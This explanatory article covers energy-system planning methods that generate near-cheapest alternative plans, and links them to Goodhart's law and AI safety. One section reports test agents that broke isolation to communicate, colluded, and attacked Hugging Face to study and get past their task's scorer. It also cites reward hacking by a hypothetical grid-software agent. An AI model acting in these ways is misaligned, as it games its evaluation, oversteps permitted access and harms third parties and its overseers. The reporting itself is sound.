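# Near-optimal alternatives in energy planning and the problem of extreme optimisation by AI agents

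## Why the best-scoring plan can be a bad plan

Energy planners use computer models to work out which power stations, cables and storage a country should build, usually by finding the plan with the lowest total cost. Many planners no longer rely on that plan alone and also consider plans that cost slightly more and differ in what gets built and where. AI safety researchers have reached a related idea, that an AI agent may be safer if it pursues its goal well but stops short of the highest score it can find. Both practices respond to the fact that a score rarely includes everything people care about.

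### The cheapest plan on paper

An optimisation problem has decision variables, constraints and an objective. The decision variables are the quantities a planner can choose, such as how much wind power to build. The constraints are the conditions every acceptable plan must meet, such as supply covering demand. The objective is the single number the planner wants to minimise or maximise, usually total cost in energy planning.

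Most large energy models are linear programmes, a simple kind of optimisation problem in which everything scales in proportion: twice as many wind farms cost twice as much and yield twice the power. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, write the general form in one line:

minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b.

Here x is the list of decision variables, c gives the cost of one unit of each, and A and b together define the constraints. Modellers accept the restriction to linear relationships because it lets computers solve very large problems.

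Suppose an island needs 1,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a year. Wind power costs €50,000 per GWh and gas power €80,000, and the island has sites for at most 700 GWh of wind. The two decision variables are the amounts of wind and gas. The cheapest plan uses 700 GWh of wind and 300 GWh of gas, and costs €59 million a year (€35 million for wind and €24 million for gas). The solver (the program that finds the optimum) uses wind up to its limit, and would do the same if wind were only €1 per GWh cheaper than gas. *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (DeCarolis, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) describes such "all-or-nothing" results as a common product of linear optimisation. Some modellers add growth limits or market-share caps to prevent them, but the paper notes that these lack a strong empirical basis.

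### What the score leaves out

Now suppose that the last 200 GWh of wind would come from turbines on a ridge above a village. The residents oppose them, and the lawsuits and delays would cost the island the equivalent of €10 million a year. The model leaves out this cost, so the cheapest plan would actually cost €69 million rather than the €59 million the model calculates. A plan that avoids the ridge, with 500 GWh each of wind and gas, would cost €65 million, as modelled.

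The true objective is everything the people concerned care about, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy objective is the measurable score or cost that a solver or an agent gets instead. The hidden cost of a plan is how much the proxy objective overstates the plan's value, here €10 million for the plan with the ridge and nothing for the plan without it. A hidden cost makes the optimum a mistake only if it is larger than the optimum's lead over some other plan. Here that lead was €6 million, so the model's cheapest plan would still have been the better one if the villagers' opposition had cost less than that.

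A worse case is an exploit, a plan that scores very well on the proxy objective because of a flaw in that objective, but badly on the true one. Suppose the island could also import power through a new cable at €80,000 per GWh, but someone types €8,000 into the data file. The solver will then buy all 1,000 GWh through the cable, at a modelled cost of €8 million and a real cost of €80 million. A person choosing plans at random would seldom pick the all-cable plan, but the solver picks it because minimising the modelled cost favours plans whose costs are understated.

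AI researchers make the same distinction under other names. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish the "true reward", which expresses what a designer wants, from the "proxy reward", which the agent maximises. The proxy may be a hand-written formula or a model fitted to people's choices between pairs of outcomes. They argue that human preferences are too complex to codify exactly either way.

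### The optimiser's curse

Typing errors are easy to fix once found. A less obvious problem remains even when every estimate is correct on average.

Suppose two plans would each cost €60 million, but the analysts do not know this. Their estimate for each plan is equally likely to be €6 million too low or €6 million too high, and the two errors are independent. The planner picks the plan with the lower estimate.

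| Estimate for plan A | Estimate for plan B | Estimate for the plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| €54m | €54m | €54m |
| €54m | €66m | €54m |
| €66m | €54m | €54m |
| €66m | €66m | €66m |

All four cases are equally likely, so the chosen plan's estimate averages €57 million. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the planner should expect to overspend by €3 million, because choosing the lowest estimate favours a plan whose cost has been underestimated.

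The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their examples. In one, three options are all truly worth zero, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (typical error) of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54, so the chosen option falls further short of its estimate when more options are compared, though each added option widens the gap by less than the one before.

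In general, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which is zero on average.

The curse is weaker when the options differ in real quality, because the best one then tends to be chosen on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, withdrew the figures they had first printed for this case, which came from a faulty simulation, but the pattern still held. The curse is also weaker when the estimates share errors. If both plans in the table depended on the same uncertain gas price, both estimates would be too low or too high together, and the average for the chosen plan would return to €60 million. Shared error matters in energy models, where most plans draw on the same inputs.

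*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that optimisation can systematically exploit prediction errors even when a model is highly accurate on its training data. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism and adjust it towards what one would have expected beforehand. This prevents the disappointment if the prior expectations are sound, but it may not change the choice. If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else separates the options, the one with the best estimate is still the best bet, although a planner who takes that estimate at face value will budget badly.

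### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers a wider range of problems, some of them worse. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down once someone uses it to control events. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The mildest is the optimiser's curse, in which the score tracks the goal imperfectly, so the winner disappoints. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a decent team, but not as good as their heights suggested. Under the causal mechanism, the score and the goal are correlated but the score does not produce the goal, just as carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. Under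 the extremal mechanism, a hard search leaves the range in which the score and the goal were related. Under the adversarial mechanism, other agents manipulate the score on purpose. *Embedded Agency* suggests that, roughly, the optimiser's curse appears first as optimisation grows stronger, and the other three follow at higher levels, with the adversarial one last. Reassuring test results under weak optimisation may therefore be little evidence of what happens under strong optimisation.

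How bad the result is depends on the distribution of the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the score further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) writes the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy, the hidden cost described above. It then examines how the expected value of G among options scoring above a threshold m changes as m rises without limit.

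If the goal G and the discrepancy ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ, the goal keeps rising with the score. With a variance of 4 for G, 1 for ξ and no correlation between them, each extra point of score comes with about four fifths of a point of the goal on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, although the correlation between score and goal among the surviving options shrinks to zero.

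If the discrepancy is instead heavy-tailed, enormous errors are still rare but far more common than under a bell curve. A very high score is then much more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good option. When the goal has light tails and the discrepancy is independent of it, the expected goal levels off below its maximum, however high the score climbs. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large errors tend to go with low true value, and the expected goal then falls towards its minimum. With their tail parameter set to 3, each doubling of the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter.

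These results describe a limit that no energy planner reaches, because no amount of searching will find a power system that costs nothing. But they show two things worth knowing about any proxy objective: how large the worst unmeasured drawbacks can be, and whether they are concentrated among the options with the best scores.

### Wrong numbers and missing parts

That question is harder to answer for some errors than for others. Energy modellers commonly distinguish parametric uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers put into a model, from structural uncertainty, which is doubt about what the model leaves out or represents too crudely. The standard example of a parametric uncertainty is the future price of gas. Another is the cost of solar panels, which modellers got badly wrong. Solar power was largely absent from model projections at the turn of the century and is now central to planning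 (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026, *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*). The villagers below the ridge are an example of structural uncertainty, as is public acceptance of carbon capture and storage. That technology features prominently in modelled routes to lower emissions, but its deployment depends on things the models represent only in part.

A planner can deal with an uncertain gas price by running the model again with a different price. This procedure is clear, but it has limits because large models have so many inputs. Elder and colleagues calculate that with 250 independent uncertain quantities, the chance is about even that at least one will be more than three standard deviations from its expected value. Rerunning the model with different inputs can't address an objection that the model has no variable for. However many gas prices the planner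 tries, the cheapest plan will still not take the village into account.

Elder and colleagues find that most studies that explore uncertainty cover only parametric uncertainty, the easier kind. DeCarolis and colleagues, who work at the US government's energy statistics agency, acknowledge that this is also true of the agency's *Annual Energy Outlook*. Yet the cheapest plan in a model is almost certainly not the cheapest plan in reality. *ORACLE* (2025), which presents a method for mapping the plans close to the optimum, says modellers can be confident of this because the future is uncertain and every model makes simplifications.

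### Agents that went after the scorer

A solver can only choose among the plans its equations describe, whereas an AI agent acts in the world and may be able to interfere with whatever computes its score.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks with an automated scorer. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two of its staff produced with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

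METR concluded that the agents' main motive for the attack was to understand how the scorer worked. Early press accounts had described it as an attempt to steal the answers, but the agents could already produce an answer for any task. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately, and that they wanted to learn how to get past that check. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

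The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but by July 13, when its period of study ended, METR had seen no sign that they had found a general way to fool the scorer. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on July 20, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The article also reports OpenAI's finding that agents behaved worst when their task might be impossible and they had a lot of time to spend on it. This fits the account of exploits above. If a task has no legitimate solution, every action that earns a passing score is an exploit, so searching longer for a passing score can only turn up exploits.

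This case is less clear-cut than the island and its cable, because the pursuit of a score does not fully explain it. METR found that agents also joined in partly from a general inclination to help their peers. The records were very long, and the investigators had to rely on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of them. Still, the records show agents recognising that the attack lay outside their assigned task and joining it anyway.

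Marklund and colleagues point out that most earlier examples of reward hacking, in which an AI earns a score in ways its designers did not intend, were harmless. They argue that the danger grows with competence, and give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid's operator. An agent that does nothing leaves the grid running as well as before, and one that acts at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. The danger comes from a highly capable agent that maximises a proxy reward based on the number of outages and on passing periodic simulation tests. Under the conditions of their model, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and still yields something of value.

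Energy planners face incomplete objectives too. They deal with them using a family of methods called modelling to generate alternatives, which searches for plans that differ from one another but cost nearly as little as the cheapest. A proposal in AI safety research looks similar. It is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random among the better-scoring of a set of ordinary actions. Could the planners' use of many nearly-best plans show how to make AI agents safer?

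## How energy planners find nearly-cheapest plans that differ

A planner who wants alternatives to the cheapest plan first decides how much extra cost to accept. This allowance, called the slack, is usually a percentage of the least cost. The near-optimal set contains every plan that satisfies the model's constraints and stays within the slack. Modelling to generate alternatives (MGA) searches this set.

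### Slack and the near-optimal set

Let f(x) be the cost of a plan x, f* the least cost the model can achieve and ε (epsilon) the slack. The near-optimal set contains every feasible plan for which

f(x) ≤ (1 + ε) f*.

MGA works in two steps. The planner first solves the model in the usual way to find f*, then adds the inequality above as a constraint and gives the solver a different objective, such as building as little wind power as possible. Any plan within the cost limit is now acceptable. Repeating the second step with other objectives can produce more plans. E. D. Brill proposed this approach in 1979 for public-sector planning, where models often lack important goals. Joseph DeCarolis applied it to energy models in 2011.

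The size of the slack is partly arbitrary. *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives* (Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025) reports that modellers usually choose a slack between 2% and 20%. That range rests on narrow evidence from British energy history and pilot studies with stakeholders. On the island described earlier, the choice determines whether the plan that keeps turbines off the ridge fits the budget. The cheapest plan costs €59 million, so a slack of 10% sets the budget at €64.9 million, just below the €65 million needed to avoid the ridge.

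### An example with wind and solar

Suppose a region needs exactly 100 units of electricity. Wind costs 1.00 per unit and solar 1.02. If the planner builds s units of solar and covers the rest with wind, the total cost is 100 + 0.02s. The cheapest plan uses only wind and costs 100.

A slack of 1% raises the budget to 101, which allows up to 50 units of solar. A slack of 2% raises it to 102, which allows 100 units, so the region could run entirely on solar. The solver returned an all-wind plan because of a price difference that a planner with a 2% slack can ignore.

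If the price of solar falls to 0.99, the optimum switches to all solar, at a cost of 99. The table shows how many units of solar a near-optimal plan can contain at each price.

| Price of solar | Cheapest plan | 1% slack | 2% slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0 | 0 to 50 | 0 to 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 to 100 | 0 to 100 |

A price change of about 3% moves the cheapest plan from one end of the range to the other, but the near-optimal set with a slack of 2% stays exactly the same.

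Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*, construct a more extreme case. Their model has one goal, and the only solution that reaches the best possible score of 100 scores 1 on a second goal that the model leaves out. Another solution scores 99 on the modelled goal and 100 on the second. They chose these numbers to make the point, and a real model may not have such a good alternative.

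The same idea works when prices are uncertain. In *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) calculate a plan's regret in each scenario, which is how much more it costs, in percent, than the cheapest plan for that scenario. They keep only the plans whose regret stays within a set limit in every scenario. If solar might cost either 1.02 or 0.99, a limit of 1% leaves the plans with 1 to 50 units of solar. The plan with the lowest worst-case regret has about 34 units, with a regret of 0.67% at either price. Minimising cost at just one of the two prices would never produce that mix.

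### Choosing what to optimise next

Most MGA methods solve the same problem over and over. They minimise a weighted sum

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

within the original constraints and the cost limit. The z's are quantities that interest the planner, such as the capacity of each technology, and the w's are weights. A positive weight pushes the solver away from a technology and a negative one pulls it towards it. As *ORACLE* points out, most methods differ only in how they choose the weights.

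The oldest method, hop-skip-jump, penalises whatever earlier plans have used. *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)* (2019) describes the version that Brill and two colleagues published in 1982. The planner finds the cheapest plan, sets a cost limit equal to its cost plus some slack, and then minimises the sum of the variables that were above zero in earlier plans. The planner repeats the search until the plans stop changing much. In later rounds, a variable's weight in the sum can go up by one each time the variable is above zero in a plan.

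In the wind-and-solar example with a slack of 1%, the all-wind plan gives wind a weight of 1 and solar a weight of 0. The solver cuts wind as far as the budget allows and returns a plan with 50 units of each. Wind has now appeared in two plans and solar in one, so the weights become 2 and 1. Wind still has the higher weight, so the solver returns the same plan and the search ends with two plans.

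One weakness is that a simple count treats one wind turbine the same as a thousand. *What is redundant and what is not?* (Lombardi, Pickering and Pfenninger, 2022) adds that many variables can have the same weight, which gives the solver little guidance. It also cites earlier tests in which hop-skip-jump missed plans with very high or very low shares of a technology.

A simpler method draws each weight at random between −1 and 1. When there are many variables, two random directions are likely to be almost at right angles, so the first few searches tend to explore different parts of the set. The searches do not depend on one another, so many computers can run them at once. With unlimited runs, the method would find every corner of the set. The wind-and-solar example has only two corners. The solver builds as much solar as the slack allows if wind has the higher weight, and none if solar does.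 With a slack of 1%, a thousand random directions will produce only plans with 0 or 50 units of solar.

*Funplex* (Funke, Brodnicke and colleagues, 2024) reuses computation that MGA normally discards. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programmes, moves from corner to corner along the boundary of the feasible region until it reaches the best one. MGA normally discards the earlier corners, although many are usable plans. Funplex keeps them and starts each new search where a similar one ended. On a small model with 450 variables, it was five times faster than existing methods, but the current version may run into memory and stability problems on large models.

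Planners can also find the smallest and largest possible amount of one technology by giving it a weight of 1 or −1 and all the others a weight of zero. Doing this for all n technologies takes at most 2n runs. To test a study's claim that a country needs bioenergy because the cheapest plan contains it, a modeller can minimise bioenergy within the budget and see how much remains, which takes little computation. Lombardi and colleagues recommend this check in their 2025 article even for studies that don't otherwise use MGA.

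Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives*, warn that readers may think they can combine any values from the resulting ranges. With a slack of 1%, wind can supply 50 to 100 units and solar 0 to 50, but a planner who picks 50 units of solar can no longer choose the amount of wind.

### Moving the same technology elsewhere

National totals say nothing about the villagers below the ridge, who care where the turbines go. Lombardi, Pickering and Pfenninger use a method called SPORES (spatially explicit practically optimal alternatives), which gives each technology a separate weight in each location. After every run, the weight goes up by the share of the local potential that the plan used:

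new weight = old weight + capacity built ÷ maximum possible capacity.

If one region has 40 gigawatts (GW) of wind out of a possible 50, its penalty rises by 0.8. A region with 10 GW out of 50 gets only 0.2, so the next plan tends to move wind there, though the total may stay the same.

A search of this kind can spend all its runs rearranging one mix of technologies. SPORES therefore runs further batches with a combined objective:

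a × (total capacity of one technology) + b × (sum of all weighted local capacities).

Each batch either minimises or maximises the chosen technology, while the second term favours new locations. The weights a and b set the balance between the two aims.

Lombardi, Pickering and Pfenninger tested four ways of updating the weights, using a model of the European power system with 97 locations and a slack of 10%. They generated 210 plans with each method. One method used the formula above, one used a count like that of hop-skip-jump, one added random numbers, and one compared each plan with the average of the earlier ones. The random and average-based methods gave more varied mixes of technologies, but fewer plans that spread onshore wind more evenly across the regions.

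They then looked for a plan without bioenergy in which onshore wind was at least 20% less concentrated than in the cheapest plan. The count and the average-based rule had produced no such plan, but the other two rules had. A planner who had only the 210 alternatives from either of the first two rules could have wrongly told stakeholders that no such plan existed.

### Mapping the whole set

A large energy model can have millions of variables because they describe how every plant and store runs throughout the year. Nobody can inspect a set of plans with that many dimensions, so planners project it onto a few quantities of interest. These quantities are z = Sx, where x is the full plan and the matrix S adds up the relevant parts of it, such as all the wind farms in a country. Every point in the projected set corresponds to at least one complete plan within the budget.

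Projection also hides differences between plans. If planners look only at total wind and total gas, a plan that builds wind farms on the ridge and one that builds the same amount offshore can map to the same point.

Planners can map the entire set when they consider only a few quantities. Kchaou, Contino and Coppitters (2025), in *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways*, did this for ways of supplying Belgium with hydrogen from Morocco. They used a slack of 10% and five quantities: the capacities of solar panels, wind turbines, batteries, electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water) and hydrogen tanks. They minimised and maximised each quantity, then computed the convex hull of the results, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. From each flat face of the hull, they searched straight outwards for a plan beyond it, then added the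 new plans and computed a larger hull. They repeated this until the hull's volume settled.

This method, known as modelling all alternatives, becomes very slow as the number of quantities grows. *ORACLE* puts the practical limit at about eight. Hajikazemi and Steinke also note that a volume that has almost stopped growing suggests little remains to discover, but does not put an upper limit on the size of the unexplored part.

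### Blending known plans

A set is convex if every blend of two members is also a member. The near-optimal set of a linear model is always convex. If two plans satisfy a linear constraint, so does any blend of them, such as 30% of one and 70% of the other. The blend's cost is the same mix of the two plans' costs, so it also stays within the budget. In the example, the plan with no solar costs 100 and the plan with 50 units costs 101. An equal blend has 25 units of solar and costs 100.5.

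Lau and colleagues use this property to let people explore new plans without running the full model again. Their tool looks for the best blend of the plans it already has, usually in seconds or less. They imagine an environmental group that wants to protect farmland and a climate group that wants fewer new gas plants. Each group could see how much of what it wants fits within the budget, and how that changes when it adds the other group's limit. The two groups could negotiate over the results as they appear.

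Blending the figures for two plans gives exact values for some properties of the blended plan and estimates for others. The land use figure is exact if land use rises in proportion to the capacity built. The running cost figure is an upper limit on the blended plan's running cost, because the operator may find a cheaper way to run the new system than a mixture of the two old schedules.

Blending fails when a choice comes in whole units. Averaging a plan that has one nuclear reactor with a plan that has none gives a plan with half a reactor, which can't be built. Models that include such choices are not convex, and the methods for blending plans and for mapping the set of nearly-cheapest plans by its geometry do not yet apply to them.

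### Measuring what a search has missed

Most MGA methods stop after a fixed number of runs, without measuring how much they have left unexplored. Evren Turan, Stefano Moret and André Bardow developed the ORACLE method to measure this.

Each search in a new direction finds a plan and proves that no near-optimal plan lies further out in that direction. Blends of the known plans form an inner region that lies entirely within the near-optimal set. The points that no search has ruled out form an outer region that contains the whole set. ORACLE looks for the point in the outer region that is furthest from the inner one. That distance is the largest possible error from using the inner region to approximate the set. ORACLE measures distance by the technology whose capacity differs most, so the result is in gigawatts. If the distance is 0.1 GW, every near-optimal plan matches some blend of known plans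 to within 0.1 GW for every technology.

This furthest point also determines where ORACLE searches next. ORACLE uses the energy model to find the near-optimal plan closest to the point and adds that plan to the inner region. If the point itself is too expensive or infeasible, ORACLE trims the outer region to exclude it.

The wind-and-solar example needs only one round. Suppose the slack is 1%, and the planner knows the all-wind plan but has ruled nothing out. The inner region is the single point at 0 units of solar and the outer region runs from 0 to 100, so the distance between them is 100. ORACLE tests the point at 100 and finds that the closest affordable plan has 50 units. Both regions now run from 0 to 50, so the distance is zero.

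Turan, Moret and Bardow compared ORACLE with five other methods on a model of Switzerland in 2050, with a slack of 10% and six types of power plant. ORACLE brought the distance below 1 GW in 30 rounds and reached the target of 0.1 GW after 144. None of the other methods got below 1 GW in 200 rounds. Random directions and the search for minimum and maximum amounts both reduced the distance from 40 GW to about 4.5 GW, though the search switched to random directions once it had found those amounts. Hop-skip-jump barely reduced the distance.

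These figures understate how well random directions and the minimum–maximum search performed, because they reflect only what can be proved from each method's own runs. Checked against ORACLE's finished map, blends of the plans from either method came within about 0.8 GW of every near-optimal plan.

The individual plans were much less complete. One near-optimal plan had moderate amounts of solar, wind, gas and gas with carbon capture. The closest plan from the minimum–maximum search had a lot of wind and no solar. Someone who looked only at the plans from that search could have concluded that a moderate mix was impossible, although a blend of them would have come close to it. Blending would have helped much less with hop-skip-jump, whose plans covered only a tiny part of the near-optimal set. Hop-skip-jump missed a design with large amounts of gas, wind and solar.

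ORACLE slows down as it collects plans because each new plan makes it harder to find the furthest point, which requires solving one optimisation problem inside another. Hajikazemi and Steinke proved that the furthest point is always at a corner of the outer region, so their version, G-ORACLE, keeps a list of the corners and calculates the distance for each. A quick test shows when an old distance is still valid, which avoided a new calculation in almost 99% of cases.

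G-ORACLE was tested on a model of the European electricity system with 2.72 million variables, using eight quantities of interest and a slack of 5%. It took at most 7 seconds to find the furthest point in each of 247 rounds. ORACLE's procedure took more than eight hours in round 94 and was stopped there.

Each round still solves the energy model twice, with median times of 232 and 159 seconds, or roughly 27 hours over 247 rounds. The map is also coarser than the Swiss one. G-ORACLE stopped when the error was at most 4% of each quantity's range, or about 44 GW for ordinary fixed solar panels. By then the outer region had more than 138,000 corners, and Hajikazemi and Steinke leave open how quickly that number grows with more than eight quantities. Schricker and colleagues also steer their searches towards the largest gaps between an inner and an outer region, and use a stopping rule designed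 for larger numbers of quantities.

### Boundary plans and typical plans

Nearly all of these methods find each alternative by optimising hard in a new direction. A weighted sum reaches its minimum on the boundary of the near-optimal set, normally at a corner. Lau and colleagues point out that even when a user searches among blends of existing plans, the solver will return one of the original plans unless the user adds a constraint.

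Plans near a corner are unusual. Suppose eight technologies could each vary independently between a minimum and a maximum. At a corner, every technology is at one of its two extremes. If a planner picked a plan at random, with every combination equally likely, the chance that all eight technologies would be within a tenth of their range from an extreme would be 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 390,000. Most plans (83%) would have at least one technology that close to an extreme. Real technologies depend on one another, so these numbers vary from model to model.

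Plans on the boundary also tend to use up the slack, the extra cost allowed. With a slack of 1%, the plan with 50 units of solar costs the full 101, while a random plan from the same range costs 100.5 on average. Some of the extra money may buy little. When Schricker and colleagues mapped the options for an industrial energy system in Germany, much of the range in each technology's capacity came from equipment that the system hardly used.

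To get typical plans, a planner has to sample the inside of the set as a separate step. Kchaou and colleagues divided their finished map into the five-dimensional equivalent of triangles and drew random blends of each piece's corners. This kind of sampling can produce around a million plans. What counts as typical still depends on the sampling rule, because an even spread over national totals, for example, is not an even spread over locations. Lau and colleagues also warn that how often a value appears among the alternatives does not show how likely it is in the real world.

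The difference between boundary plans and typical plans matters most when the model contains a mistake. Suppose a model wrongly leaves out the land that solar farms need. If the cheapest plan has no solar, the mistake does not affect it. A search for the plan with the most solar within the budget will find the plan most affected by the mistake, whereas a random plan from inside the set will almost always be affected less.

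## How fragile least-cost plans are

Critics often call least-cost plans brittle, which can mean that very different plans may cost almost the same, that a plan may turn out to be expensive if prices differ from the forecast, or that countries may build something other than what the plan recommends. Each claim needs its own evidence and has different consequences for planners.

### Large changes for little money

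Modellers call an optimum flat when a plan can differ greatly from the cheapest one without costing much more. Lombardi and colleagues measured this by pooling six studies, which covered individual European countries, the western United States and Europe as a whole. When plans were allowed to cost up to 2% more than the cheapest one, the amount of wind power could differ from that in the cheapest plan by up to 47%, and the amount of solar power by up to 68%.

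These percentages are shares of all the renewable capacity in the cheapest plan. If that plan has 60 GW of wind and 40 GW of solar, a change of 68% means 68 GW, enough to raise solar to 108 GW. Dividing by the total lets Lombardi and colleagues include technologies that the cheapest plan leaves out. The figures are the largest changes in the pooled studies, so other systems may allow smaller changes. The largest changes in wind and solar may also come from different plans.

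A slack of 2% can be a lot of money, about €15.6 billion in *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023), a study of Europe's route to net zero emissions. But nobody can forecast the cost of an energy system decades ahead to within 2%, so a 2% difference in modelled cost is weak evidence that one plan would really be cheaper than another.

The first small increase in allowed cost tends to widen the choice of plans the most. Schricker and colleagues modelled a German industrial site and found that the average range of capacities at 2.5% extra cost was about 30% as wide as at 10%. At 3.5%, it was about 60% as wide. The first departures from the least-cost plan involve swapping technologies that cost nearly the same, such as gas boilers and electric boilers when electricity is cheap. Later departures require more expensive substitutes.

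A flat optimum makes the cheapest plan a poor guide to what to build, but it does not make the model's estimate of the least cost any worse. Lombardi and colleagues accept that a single least-cost run may be enough for someone who only wants a rough estimate of the total cost. Flatness also means that picking the wrong plan adds little to the modelled cost, so planners can choose on other grounds, such as where the turbines go.

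### Plans built for one future

In the earlier example with wind and solar, the cheapest plan switched from all wind to all solar when the price of solar fell from 1.02 to 0.99. A region that had already built only wind would have paid 100 instead of 99, or about 1% too much. A wrong forecast can therefore change the cheapest plan completely but add little to the cost, so showing that the cheapest plan changes is not enough to show that planning for the wrong future is expensive.

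Regret is the percentage by which a plan costs more than the cheapest plan for the same scenario. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the idea in 1951. A plan's worst-case regret is its highest regret in any of the scenarios. In *Low-regret pathways for the energy transition under uncertainty*, Wiest, Turan and colleagues (2026) explain why regret suits energy planning better than plain cost. Much of a plan's cost depends on fuel prices, which a single country can do little about. If gas becomes expensive, almost every plan costs more. Comparing a plan's cost with the lowest possible cost in the same scenario separates the effect of the planner's decision from the general price level.

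Schricker and colleagues applied this measure to an industrial site that needs steam, heating, cooling and electricity between 2025 and 2045. They used seven scenarios for the prices of electricity, natural gas, hydrogen and the carbon dioxide certificates that companies must buy to cover their emissions. The certificate price in 2045 ranged from about €74 to €700 per tonne. They calculated the cheapest plan for each scenario as if the site's owners knew its prices in advance, then tested each plan in all seven scenarios. Each plan's equipment stayed the same, but the site could run it differently as prices changed.

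The worst-case regrets of these plans ranged from 6.1% to 30.9%. Schricker and colleagues also looked for the plan with the lowest worst-case regret, which was 2.2%.

The difference comes mostly from whether a plan connects the site to the natural gas grid, the hydrogen grid or both. Natural gas is the cheaper fuel in five of the scenarios and hydrogen in two, and each plan built for a known future commits to the cheaper fuel in that future. A plan's regret averaged 3.2% in scenarios where its fuel was cheaper and 10.4% in the others. The 30.9% regret came from testing the plan built for the cheapest gas in the scenario where gas and its certificates cost the most. The plan with the lowest worst-case regret connects the site to both grids. In 2030 it installs boilers that can burn either fuel, and they run on natural gas until the hydrogen connection arrives in 2040.

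The hedged plan was certain to do better in this comparison, because Schricker and colleagues chose it for its low worst-case regret in the same seven scenarios. The study's contribution is to measure the size of the gap. An eighth scenario could make the hedged plan look worse. The model also fixes all investments at the start, whereas a real company could change course after a few years of rising gas prices, which would probably reduce the 30.9%. The figures describe one small site that buys much of its energy at market prices, so they may not apply to a whole country.

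The hedged plan is itself an optimum, which Schricker and colleagues found by minimising worst-case regret instead of the cost in one scenario. Their comparison therefore supports including several futures in the objective, but it provides little evidence about whether a planner should stop short of the best score.

Planners who model many futures still have to decide how to weigh them. Suppose the price of solar in the earlier example has a 90% chance of being 0.99 and a 10% chance of being 1.02. Building only solar has no regret at the lower price and a regret of 2% at the higher one, or 0.2% on average. The plan with about 34 units of solar has a regret of 0.67% at either price. A planner who wants the lowest average regret would build only solar, while one who wants the lowest worst-case regret would choose the mix.

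Wiest and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in a model of Switzerland's route to net zero by 2050. They generated 1,000 scenarios by varying population, the economy, technology costs, import costs, behaviour, climate and weather. They condensed the resulting 1,000 least-cost pathways into six typical states of the energy system, which can follow one another in 20 different sequences. Among the three sequences they compared in detail, the best choice depended on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk. The best system for 2050 also depended on what the country had built by 2035, so planners can't choose a target for 2050 and leave the route until later.

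The size of the regret also depends on how strictly a country has to follow its plan. Wiest and colleagues let most capacities vary by 5% either way. With a much narrower band, small mismatches would count as regret. With a very wide one, the plan would hardly commit the country to anything, so the country could adapt freely and the regret would approach zero.

### Plans that are acceptable in every scenario

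Planners who want a choice of robust plans can combine regret with near-optimal sets. Aleksander Grochowicz and three colleagues applied this to weather in *Intersecting near-optimal spaces* (2022). The cheapest European power system depends on the weather year used, because windy and calm years favour different equipment. But the near-optimal sets for different years overlap, and any plan in the overlap costs close to the minimum in each of those years.

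The wind and solar example shows how the overlap depends on the slack. The table gives the units of solar in plans within the budget.

| Slack | Solar costs 1.02 | Solar costs 0.99 | Acceptable at both prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 to 25 | 50.5 to 100 | none |
| 1% | 0 to 50 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 50 |
| 2% | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |

With a slack of 0.5%, there are many near-optimal plans at each price, but none is near-optimal at both. Plans that are near-optimal at both prices first appear at a slack of about 0.67%, the lowest worst-case regret any plan can achieve. On the German site, the equivalent figure is 2.2%, so no plan there stays within 2% of the least cost in every scenario.

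Generating alternatives separately for each scenario does not ensure that they are near-optimal in other scenarios. Schricker and colleagues point out that an earlier study of the British electricity system sampled many sets of input prices and generated alternatives for each set, but did not check whether an alternative remained near-optimal under the others. A large collection of such plans may contain few that a cautious planner would want.

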